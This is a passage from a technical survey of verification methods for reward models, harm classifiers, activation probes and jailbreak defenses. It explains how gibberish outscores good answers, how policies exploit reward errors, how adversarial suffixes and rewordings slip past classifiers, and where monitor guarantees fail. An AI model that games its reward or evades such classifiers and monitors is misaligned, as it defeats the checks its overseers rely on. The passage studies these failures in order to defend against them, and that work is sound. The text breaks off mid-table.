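Because each search takes only minutes, it can be repeated many times. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 54 versions of the prompt to investigate the source of the difference between "love" and "freedom". It used a word list from psychology that separates agency (words such as "success" and "capability") from communion (words such as "friends" and "relationships"). In the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. In the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

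They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings, and scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Another group's pair of models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons with a somewhat different method, still showed a large gap. Before any reward training, the language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the same words.

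### Why enumeration stops at two tokens

The table converts the number of possible responses into search time at 1,000 scores a second.

| Free tokens | Responses, 128,000-token vocabulary | Time | Responses, 256,000-token vocabulary | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 128,000 | 2 minutes | 256,000 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 190 days | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 years |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 530,000 years |

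A well-funded laboratory could run the search in the second row. At this rate, a thousand chips would score every two-token response from the smaller vocabulary in under five hours, but scoring every three-token response would take them 66 years.

For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a heuristic that repeatedly swaps tokens, using the gradient to pick promising swaps. On the smallest Gemma-based model, it found responses of two or three tokens to the "greatest" prompt that scored above 9. The exact maximum over one-token responses was 4.56, which shows that the maximum for one length is not an upper bound for longer responses.

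The 2026 follow-up calls these longer responses near-optimal, but nobody has measured how close to optimal they are. Enumeration could do that. A tester could run the heuristic with one free token and count how often it finds the known maximum. A tester could also score every two-token response from the Gemma vocabulary, which would take about a week on 100 chips, and compare the true maximum with the heuristic's best.

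### What a maximum would add to known failures

Heuristic search has already found severe failures at full length. On a top-ranked reward model, Zhang and colleagues' gibberish far outscored GPT-5's answers, as did the variant with a different model's vocabulary, which averaged +33.6. For a prompt asking for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble that included repeated programming terms scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A second reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, failed in the same way on a smaller scale. The two kinds of gibberish averaged +16.9 and +14.8, while GPT-5's answers averaged +8.1 and random tokens averaged −7.9.

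These responses already disprove the property that no bad response outscores a good one, so a solver isn't needed to check it. Exact search would find the highest possible score, but that number alone is of limited use. A developer could cap it at 20 by clipping every score, but the gibberish would still tie with the best answers and beat the rest.

An upper bound matters more after an attempted repair. *reWordBench* (2025) proposes training reward models to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase, and finds that this also makes them more robust to other kinds of change not seen in training. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on the gibberish itself. If the same attack then fails, only a proof, such as an upper bound, can show that the failures are gone.

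No current method can supply that proof for full-length responses, but enumeration can for small edits, even on a large model. For example, it can check whether inserting any single token at any position in a bad 500-token response raises its score above that of a good reference answer. With 501 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 64 million candidates. Scoring them all takes about 18 hours at 1,000 scores a second, although texts of this length need several chips to reach that rate. Checking only tokens appended at the end takes about two minutes per response. These guarantees are narrow, but they are exact and hold for the real network.

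### A certificate for the last layer

The closest result to a verifier's certificate in this area covers only the reward model's head. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents SignCert-PO, a training method that relies on the head being linear. That linearity also makes it possible to compute the exact worst-case score over a box of vectors.

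Ono and colleagues use a kind of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The researchers ask how much the head would have to change to flip the sign.

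Let the score be w·h + b, and let d be the difference between a response's vector h and the group's average vector. The constant b cancels, so the advantage is w·d. If the weights change from w to w + δ, the advantage changes by δ·d. For a δ of length ε, this is at most ε‖d‖ in size, where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The sign therefore cannot flip as long as ε is smaller than

Δ = |w·d| / ‖d‖.

This is the certified radius. It is exact, because a change of length Δ in the right direction brings the advantage to zero.

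For example, let w = (1, 0), and let three responses differ from the group average by (3, 4), (3, 0) and (−6, −4). Their advantages are 3, 3 and −6. The first response has a radius of 3/5 = 0.6, and the second has a radius of 3/3 = 1. Moving the head a distance of 0.6, to (0.64, −0.48), reduces the first advantage to 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4 = 0. The first response is more fragile than the second because most of its difference from the average lies in a direction to which the current head gives zero weight.

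SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.5, the first response keeps 17% of its influence on training and the second keeps 50%. If ε is larger than Δ, the factor is negative, which reverses the response's effect on training.

Ono and colleagues tested this with a large "gold" model standing in for human preferences and a smaller reward model trained on its judgments. A 1-billion-parameter policy learned to summarize posts, and the gold model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The policy won 21% of comparisons after ordinary training and 60% with SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of six experiments. In the sixth, it won 66%, about the same as ordinary training and well below a rival method's 78%. The researchers chose each method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

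The certificate covers bounded changes to the head's weights, with the text held fixed. It proves that every head within a certain distance of the current one would give this response, in this group, the same sign, but it does not cover other responses. It also takes the backbone's vectors as given, so gibberish whose vector differs from the average mainly along w has a large radius and keeps most of its influence. In tests, responses with larger radii also tended to keep their sign when noise was added to the whole reward model (a rank correlation of 0.72) or to the input embeddings (0.67). These correlations are evidence that the radius tracks fragility more broadly, but they do not guarantee it.

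### Does training ever reach the worst case?

A developer could object that the global maximum is irrelevant. RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, so the policy may never produce the strange text that scores highest. Zhang and colleagues switched this penalty off in their attack.

The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's responses y. Here π(y) is the probability that the policy produces y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use the known exact solution to this problem. The best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

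π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ),

where r(y) is its reward. A high score can make up for a low starting probability, but the price rises with every unlikely token.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for example, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used search to find a high-scoring string of 133 tokens. The natural logarithm of its probability under the starting model was about −1,340. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With λ = 0.01, as in Ono and colleagues' main experiments, the string would need a reward about 13 points above average before the best policy used it often, but its reward was only 2 or 3 points above. The objection is even stronger when a system samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, because a string with probability p then appears with probability at most Np.

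The penalty gives much less protection against flaws that already appear in the starting model's responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a flattering phrase that the reward model overrates. A policy that always uses the phrase has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With λ = 0.01, an extra 0.07 points of reward offsets the penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages responses that were unlikely at the start but doesn't stop the policy from losing other good responses, so it can collapse onto a few "shortcuts". The size of λ also matters. In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's scores collapsed at λ = 0.001 with or without SignCert-PO.

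A policy can also exploit a rare but enormous reward error despite the penalty. Suppose the starting model produces a flawed response with probability e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, and the response's reward is 1,000 points too high. A policy that produces it 1% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.05 from the starting model, and its average reward is about 10 points higher. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the rewards of the starting model's responses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement. The two open reward models they sampled looked mostly light-tailed. Proving an upper bound on the reward, or clipping it, would rule out this failure.

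A specification can take the starting model into account. Let y* be a good reference answer, and require that

r(y) + λ ln π₀(y) ≤ r(y*) + λ ln π₀(y*)

for every bad response y. By the formula above, this holds exactly when the best possible policy produces no bad response more often than the reference answer. A solver would have to encode the starting language model as well as the reward model, which makes an infeasible problem larger. The property also limits each bad response separately, so a million of them could still add up to most of what the policy writes. And real training doesn't reach the best possible policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short of it, while picking the best of N samples came close.

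A simpler specification covers only responses to which the starting model gives a probability of at least q. Probabilities sum to 1, so there are at most 1/q such responses, and enumeration becomes possible again. A program builds responses token by token and abandons any beginning whose probability falls below q. With q at one in a million and up to 20 tokens, it extends at most 20 million beginnings and scores at most a million complete responses, which takes about six hours at 1,000 of these steps a second. The search is exact for that set, but the set contains little beyond short answers. If every token had a probability of one half, a response of 20 tokens would fall just below the threshold, and almost everything a chatbot writes is longer than that.

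## What has exact verification shown about harm classifiers and monitors?

Researchers have run exact solvers on text classifiers, but apparently not on reward models. In the classifier work, a large backbone or separate encoder first turns the text into a vector, and the proofs cover only the small network that processes that vector.

### Questions a chatbot must recognize

Casadio and colleagues were the first to use a complete SMT-based verifier, Marabou, on text. They chose two filters whose mistakes could have legal or medical consequences. One recognizes when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other recognizes medical questions. Their method became safeNLP, a benchmark in the annual verification competition. Each question in it takes four steps to build:

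1. Take a sentence that the filter should catch, and generate variants with typos, changed words and rephrasings by a language model.
2. Use Sentence-BERT, a network that places sentences with similar meanings close together, to represent every variant as a point in a 30-dimensional space.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Ask whether the classifier gives the right label at every point in the box.

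The classifier has only 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The benchmark has 1,080 randomly chosen questions about whether a given box of inputs contains a point that the classifier gets wrong, with a limit of 20 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all of them in 2026, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues report 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. The classifier therefore gets at least one point wrong in about 60% of the boxes, even though its training included attacks inside similar boxes.

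SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, also found all 662 counterexamples, so finding them did not require exact search. Its attack follows gradients, which seems to matter, because SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box, found only 203. But SuperSimple could prove only 161 of the 418 true properties. For the other 257, a tester with only an attack and simple bounds would not have known whether a failure existed.

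### Boxes that miss new paraphrases

A proof over one of these boxes is useful if new ways of asking the same question also fall inside it. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating further rewordings and counting how many fell inside the verified regions. With plain cubes around each sentence, containing more rewordings made verification harder. Boxes built from paraphrases were easier to verify and contained more rewordings. They compared the volumes of the regions and attributed part of this improvement to a better size and part to a better shape.

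The study also considered three explanations for why training on attacks makes such networks easier to verify: the extra examples, the attacks in general, or keeping the attacks inside regions built from paraphrases. The experiments favored the last explanation. Training with the strongest rewording method produced networks that were easier to verify whatever the shape of the regions.

A simple calculation suggests why boxes miss so many new sentences. Suppose a box is built from *n* paraphrases, and a new one comes from the same source. On any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 values, so it falls outside the box with probability 2/(*n* + 1), or about 9.5% for 20 paraphrases. If the coordinates were independent, the new paraphrase would fall within the limits on all 30 only about 5% of the time. Real coordinates are partly related, which raises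 this figure, but a box still needs many examples before it contains most new paraphrases.

### Boxes around 10,000 toxic texts

Kezins and colleagues applied the same idea to larger models. They trained three classifiers of their own from BERT, GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each one and recorded the final vector that the backbone passes to the head. Before drawing a box around these vectors, they rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the box smaller. They rotated the head's weights to match, so every score stayed the same.

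The one-pass calculation for a linear head then gives the exact lowest score over the box. If coordinate xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest value of w·x + b, the head's output before the sigmoid, is

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_d l_d, w_d u_d) + b,

where d is the number of coordinates. If σ(z_min) exceeds the threshold, the head flags every vector in the box. For the Llama classifier, with 4,096 coordinates, the whole proof takes about 8,000 multiplications.

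For each classifier, Kezins and colleagues tested one large box and a set of smaller boxes around clusters of similar vectors. They used two thresholds, one that best separated toxic from harmless test texts and one low enough to catch every toxic test text. Every combination returned SAT, meaning that a counterexample exists. They report one result per set of smaller boxes, so some boxes in a set may have passed. The table shows results at the first threshold, except for its last column, which comes from a probabilistic method discussed below.

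| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic test texts caught | Harmless test texts flagged | Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | Mixture coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.070 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.002 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.003 | 80% |

### Why the large boxes had to fail

Kezins and colleagues conclude that the classifiers have safety holes that red-teaming could miss. The holes are real, but the boxes add little evidence for them. Each classifier had already scored at least one of the 10,000 toxic texts below both thresholds. The large box contains the vector of every text used to build it, so its lowest score cannot be higher than the failing text's score. The text scores therefore guaranteed the SAT answer for the large box. This argument may not apply to the smaller boxes,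 because the clustering method leaves out scattered vectors, which may have included those of the failing texts.

Some boxes would also have failed with a perfect classifier. In a test of GPT-2's large box, built from 9,900 of the texts, dozens of the 100 harmless test texts fell inside it. The classifier wrongly flagged only 25 harmless texts, so it must have correctly scored others in the box below the threshold. The property "everything in this box is harmful" was therefore false, and any SAT result was partly due to a badly chosen box.

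The boxes also missed toxic texts, with GPT-2's large box containing 83% of new ones and Llama's 23%. Kezins and colleagues infer that Llama spreads its representations of harm over a much wider area, but the number of coordinates could explain much of the difference. If the coordinates were independent, then by the ranking argument above, a box built from 9,900 texts would contain a new text about 86% of the time with 768 coordinates (the size of the smallest GPT-2) and about 44% of the time with 4,096. Fitting the axes to the same texts probably lowers both figures, because the ranges then suit those texts better than new ones.

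### The corner of the box

Now suppose a developer builds a box only from texts that the classifier catches. The box can still fail. Take a head with weights (2, −1), no constant and a threshold of 0.6, and two known harmful texts with vectors (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.8):

- The first gives 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, so its score is σ(1) = 0.73.
- The second gives 2 × 1 − 0.8 = 1.2, so its score is σ(1.2) = 0.77.

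Both points pass. The box around them allows x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.8. The first weight is positive and the second is negative, so the score is lowest at the corner (0.5, 0.8). That corner gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a score of 0.55, which is below the threshold, so the answer is SAT.

This is a safety problem only if some harmful text produces the vector (0.5, 0.8). Of the two known texts, the one with the higher first coordinate also has the higher second coordinate. If the backbone always follows this pattern, no text produces that vector, but otherwise a harmful text might, and it would go undetected. The head's weights can't be used to determine which is the case.

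The choice of axes can reverse the answer for the same classifier and texts. A box rotated to lie along the line through the two points has no width, so it contains only the points between them. All of these score at least 0.73, so the answer becomes UNSAT.

Casadio and colleagues describe the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing the known points, as the ideal region, but note that it takes too much computation to find accurately in many dimensions. A linear head can be checked without computing the hull. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of known vectors, so its value of w·x + b is the same weighted average of their values and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Scoring each known text therefore gives the exact worst case over the hull. Checking a box around the same points adds only the space outside the hull, where it is least clear that any text exists.

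In high dimensions, the worst corner of the box is usually far from every text. Suppose all 4,096 rotated coordinates contribute equally to the variation in w·x, and each ranges over four standard deviations on either side of its average. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of w·x is only √4096 = 64 times that of a single coordinate's contribution. The worst corner moves all 4,096 coordinates in the harmful direction at once, which puts w·x 4 × 64 = 256 standard deviations below its average. The lowest of 10,000 texts would typically be about four below. A few directions probably dominate in a real classifier, which would make the corner less extreme, but a search over a large box would still return SAT for many good classifiers. An UNSAT answer would be much stronger evidence, because it would hold even at that corner.

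### Coverage by a mixture model

The probabilistic method replaces the box with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the 10,000 vectors. If a Gaussian has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then w·x + b is normally distributed with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The threshold τ corresponds to ln(τ/(1 − τ)) before the sigmoid. A Gaussian's coverage is the share of the w·x + b distribution above that value, and the method averages coverage over the Gaussians. For example, a threshold of 0.6 corresponds to 0.405 before the sigmoid. If w·x + b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, its mean is 1.19 standard deviations above 0.405, so coverage is 88%.

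BERT's 55% describes the fitted clouds, not the share of toxic texts it catches, which was 86% on the test set at the same threshold. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts scored above the threshold would have measured the same thing without assuming any shape. The 55% also describes texts drawn at random from the fitted distribution, whereas an attacker would choose the lowest-scoring ones.

Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its coverage from 55% to 100%. The BERT mixture has only one cloud, so these two figures imply that its average value before the sigmoid is close to 0, which corresponds to a score of about 0.5. Many toxic texts would then score close to the original threshold, which explains why lowering it raised coverage so much. However, the lower threshold also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts. A similar change for GPT-2 raised coverage from 90% to 98%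 and flagged 83 of the harmless texts.

### Exact bounds for linear probes

A linear probe is the same kind of function as these heads, but it reads activations from inside a model that is doing other work. Let its score before the sigmoid be s(a) = w·a + b. If the activation vector a can move by a distance of up to r in any direction, the lowest possible score is exactly

s(a) − r‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The probe loses the most when a moves directly against w. A verdict of "harmful" is therefore safe for any r below (s(a) − t)/‖w‖, where t is the threshold before the sigmoid. With the weights (2, −1) from the example, ‖w‖ is √5, or about 2.24. The text at (0.5, 0) has a score of 1 and a threshold of 0.405, so its safe radius is 0.595/2.24, or about 0.27. This resembles the certified radius in SignCert-PO, except that there the weights moved and the text's vector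 stayed fixed.

Many monitors combine scores from several tokens. If each token's activation can move independently by up to r, the largest possible drop in either the average score or the highest score is exactly r‖w‖.

Distance in activation space is a meaningful measure of rounding error, though it has no obvious meaning for changes in wording. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how far activations move when the same text runs in a batch of a different size. In two 8-billion-parameter models using bfloat16, the median movement was about 1% of the vector's length. A proof with r at that level would show that a rounding error of typical size cannot change the verdict on a given text, but a full guarantee would need an upper limit that holds for every text.

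Khatri also trained 768 probes on spam and film-review sentiment, rather than harm, and compared their verdicts between runs. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. This is much lower than the worst case suggests, because random movement rarely points directly against w. If the noise were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, it would typically change the score by about 1/64 of r‖w‖. That figure is only a rough guide, because the real noise is larger in the directions in which the activations vary most.

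A ball large enough to cover a change of wording is much harder to verify. Khatri found that in an early layer, the vectors from two runs typically differed by about 0.3% of the vector's length when the runs were processing the same token, and by about 100% when they were processing different tokens. A ball with a radius of 100% of the vector's length contains the zero vector, whose score is b. The probe can be proven to flag everything in that ball only if it also flags the zero vector, which would be strange for a detector. Rewording may have a smaller effect in later layers.

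Rounding can also change the text a model generates. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the text by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. The probe's verdict at that token changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. A proof about a small ball does not cover the changes between differing texts, because the probe's input then comes from different tokens.

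### Small nonlinear probes

Khatri's other probes had one or three hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. These are ordinary ReLU networks, so the mixed-integer encoding used for the toy reward head works for them unchanged. Developers usually rescale the inputs first, but that step is linear and can be merged into the first layer. If the activations lie in a ball of radius r, the limits on each first-layer neuron's input are also exact. For a neuron with incoming weights v whose input is h at the ball's center, they are h − r‖v‖ and h + r‖v‖.

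No published study seems to have run such a solver on an activation probe, but the sizes look manageable. A probe with three hidden layers has 768 ReLUs, and its input has 4,096 coordinates if it reads an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The competition's CORA benchmark has image classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs and up to 3,072 inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 84% of its questions with about 30 seconds for each. Checking small balls around an activation should be practical in many cases. Wide boxes around many different texts would leave more neurons unstable and could take far longer to check. Probes take little compute to retrain, so a developer could train one on attacks inside the chosen regions, as Casadio and colleagues did with their classifiers.

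### What a proof about vectors adds for text

A proof over a region of vectors adds nothing for an existing text, because running the classifier on that text gives its score. It also adds little for new texts of the same kind as the test set. If 83% of new toxic texts land in a region where the head provably flags everything, the classifier catches at least 83% of them. But scoring all the new texts would measure the catch rate directly, including texts that land outside the region.

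The proof becomes useful when someone chooses text to get past the filter, because an attacker can succeed only by finding wording that moves the vector out of the region. Whether such wording exists depends on the backbone.

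## Which weaker guarantees reach language-model scale?

Exact solvers can handle only the head because the backbone is too large to encode. Several weaker methods also cover the backbone because they only need to run the model, not encode its weights. Each gives up something that exact search provides, such as full coverage of the inputs or a guarantee about the original network.

### Removing what an attacker may have added

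*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called erase-and-check. It runs a safety classifier on the prompt as received, then on the versions with the last 1, 2, and so on up to d tokens removed. If the classifier flags any version, the system blocks the prompt. This requires few checks because, although there are about 10¹⁰² ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt, there are only 20 ways to remove between one and 20 tokens from it.

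The guarantee has a three-line proof:

1. Let P be a harmful prompt that the classifier flags, and let an attacker send P + α, where α has at most d tokens.
2. One of the versions checked lacks exactly the tokens of α, so it is P.
3. The classifier flags P, so the system blocks P + α.

The proof depends only on how the classifier labels P, so it works for a network of any size. But it assumes that the added text starts at a token boundary. If the attacker's first letters merge with the last word of P into a new token, no version is exactly P.

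The cost depends on where the attacker may add text. This table counts the classifier runs for an input of 100 tokens:

| Added text | Growth with input length n | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | d | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | nd | 1,811 |
| Two blocks of up to 20 tokens each | (nd)² | about 1.3 million |
| Up to 6 tokens scattered anywhere | nᵈ | about 1.3 billion |

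Under attack, the system is guaranteed to catch at least the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches without an attack. Kumar and colleagues measured that share at 92% on 520 harmful prompts when they prompted Llama 2 to act as the classifier. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, caught all 120 of its test prompts. Without the erasing step, an attack that added only 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

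This guarantee causes more false alarms, because a harmless prompt can look harmful when cut short. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a". With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues tested blocks inserted anywhere in the prompt only up to 12 tokens with Llama 2, because accuracy and speed deteriorated. Checking for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt, even though the test prompts were short.

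Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only additions to a prompt that the classifier already flags, not rewordings of that prompt. Unlike exact search, the method proves nothing about the classifier itself.

### Averaging over random corruptions

Randomized smoothing replaces a detector's output on a text with the average of its outputs on randomly corrupted copies. For example, a system can make many copies of the text, mask each token with probability β, run the detector on each copy, and block the text if the detector flags more than a fraction τ of the copies.

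Suppose the detector flags a share p of the copies of a harmful text, and an attacker then replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ the masks hide all d of them, and in that case the original and the altered text produce the same copies. On all other copies the detector may fail completely. These make up a share 1 − βᵈ, so the detector still flags at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the altered text's copies. With β = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.4 after one replaced token, 0.15 after two and 0.025 after three.

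*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any kind of random corruption. It uses a knapsack problem to find the worst detector among all those that flag a share p of the original's copies. Each possible corrupted text is an item. Its weight is its probability when the system corrupts the original, and its value is its probability when the system corrupts the altered text. The solver must reach a total weight of p with the smallest total value, so it takes the items with the lowest value per unit of weight first. With masking, every copy that shows one of the replaced words has zero value, because the altered text can never produce it. Together these items weigh 1 − βᵈ. Every other item's value equals its weight, which gives the formula above.

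This bound is the best possible using p alone. A tighter one would need information about the particular network, which an exact solver uses. Smoothing does not use that information, so it applies even to GPT-4o, whose weights are not public.

The certified changes are small. With Llama 3 8B as the detector and β = 0.25, Chen and colleagues certified suffixes averaging 6.41 tokens, while attacks commonly use suffixes of 20 tokens. With β = 0.5, the average was about 12. For replacements anywhere in the text, the averages across four models ranged from 1.00 to 2.02 tokens, with GPT-4o the highest. Chen and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would average only 2.12, since changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake".

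The longer certificates also require a system that blocks text on very little evidence. At β = 0.25, the masks hide all six of a given set of tokens in only about one copy in 4,100. To certify six tokens with masking, the detector must flag more than 99.97% of the harmful text's copies, and the system must block any text if the detector flags even 0.025% of its copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets its requirement takes about 12,000 copies with no misses. As β approaches 1, the masks hide the whole suffix, and smoothing gives the same unlimited guarantee as deleting it.

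Chen and colleagues also tested defenses without randomness. They improved an existing gradient-based attack by making it split text into tokens the same way during the search and the final test, then used it against three open chat models with 20-token suffixes. The defenses were a filter for unlikely text and three methods that add safety prompts. Of the 12 combinations of model and defense, 11 resisted the attack on 0% of requests and one on 2%. Randomized defenses resisted on 62% to 88%, but Chen and colleagues think these figures are too high. A suffix such as "do not answer this question" should be able to change a detector's verdict, so they conclude that the randomness kept the attack from finding failures. For 20-token suffixes at this level of noise, the attack therefore overestimates robustness, and the certificate doesn't cover suffixes long enough to correct the estimate.

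### Searching a model's responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompt and searches the outputs instead. It bounds the probability that a language model's response to that prompt has a given property, such as containing no toxic text. An automatic checker decides whether each complete response has the property.

The search uses branch-and-bound on a token trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out the beginning of a response. Running the model once at any node gives the probability of every possible next token. The search always extends the most probable unresolved path. Its lower bound on the probability that a response passes the check is the total probability of the complete responses that have passed, and its upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.

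Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can begin in three ways: "Sorry" (probability 0.6), "Sure" (0.3) or "Well" (0.1).

1. At the start nothing is resolved, so the probability of a harmless reply lies between 0 and 1.
2. The tool extends "Sorry". The reply ends there with probability 0.54 and continues with probability 0.06. The short reply is harmless, so the lower bound rises to 0.54.
3. The tool extends "Sure". One complete harmful reply has probability 0.24, and the other continuations share 0.06. The upper bound falls to 0.76.

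After three runs of the model, the true probability lies between 0.54 and 0.76. The gap of 0.22 is the total probability of the unresolved paths (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.1). Both bounds are valid at every step, so a tester can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order resolves every path above a given probability in fewer runs.

The evaluation covered five open models, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Most prompts combined an ordinary benchmark request with instructions designed to break the model's safeguards. A prompt counts as risky if the tool proves that the model has more than a 10% chance of giving a response that violates the property, as safe if it proves that the chance is at most 10%, and as open if it proves neither.

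| Model | Leaked email addresses: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
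| Llama 3.3 70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches the same kind of tree and steers toward branches that look harmful. It bounds the probability of harm only from below, so it can prove a prompt risky but never safe. The search took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks and a few seconds on the email task. Another method, which samples whole responses and adds up their probabilities, is also sound, but on toxicity it proved 7.6 times fewer prompts risky while using 4.4 times as many runs.

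These are proofs about models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they cover only the prompts tested. If an attacker adds one word, the search must start again. Because the 300 prompts were a random sample, the results also imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 46% of the insecure-code prompts in the full collection of 4,096 are risky for the Llama model. This estimate does not cover new prompts that an attacker writes.

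Responses were also limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. Longer responses spread their probability over far more paths. Making the search ten times finer took five to seven times as many runs, and even the finest setting left 99 of 300 code prompts unresolved for the 4-billion-parameter model. Small variations in the served model's probabilities changed the verdict on three to six prompts out of 300 between identical runs.

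The checker can be any deterministic program, including a safety classifier. The toxicity checker was Detoxify, a learned classifier, so its mistakes carry over to the proofs. A developer could also use "the reward model scores this response above 20" as the property. The result would bound how often the policy writes such responses to a given prompt, but not the reward model's maximum score. This would extend the enumeration of likely responses described earlier by also accounting for the probability of the responses left out.

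### A bound that covers every prompt

Domain certification gives a guarantee for all prompts, but about one response at a time. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a capable model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted topic. L proposes a response y of N tokens to the prompt x. The system accepts it only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where k is a setting chosen by the developer, and otherwise tries again, up to T times. The probability that the system ever gives response y is therefore at most

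2^(kN) · T · G(y),

whatever the prompt, because G never reads the prompt. If the guide gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 1%, then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. With k = 5 and T = 1, no prompt can produce that response with probability above about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Emde and colleagues built a medical system from Llama 3 8B and a 184-million-parameter guide model. When they capped the probability of every off-topic test response at 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical responses, and its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. With a cap of 10⁻¹⁰, the score fell to 47.7%.

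Many off-topic responses could still add up to a large probability, as with the earlier RLHF limit on each bad response. The guide also measures whether a response is on topic, not whether it is harmful. A system for tax advice might tell someone who asks how often to shower "Once a year", because that is a fine answer to a question about tax returns. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

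### Proofs built from a model's mechanism

Unlike the methods so far, compact proofs depend on looking inside the network. Researchers work out how a network computes its answer, then use that explanation to shorten a proof about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny transformers that take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and, based on the dimensions given, about 8,300 parameters.

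The mechanism is simple. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. A proof can use this structure to avoid running all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. One of the proofs checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers and covers the rest by a general argument. These are the average results:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
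| --- | --- | --- |
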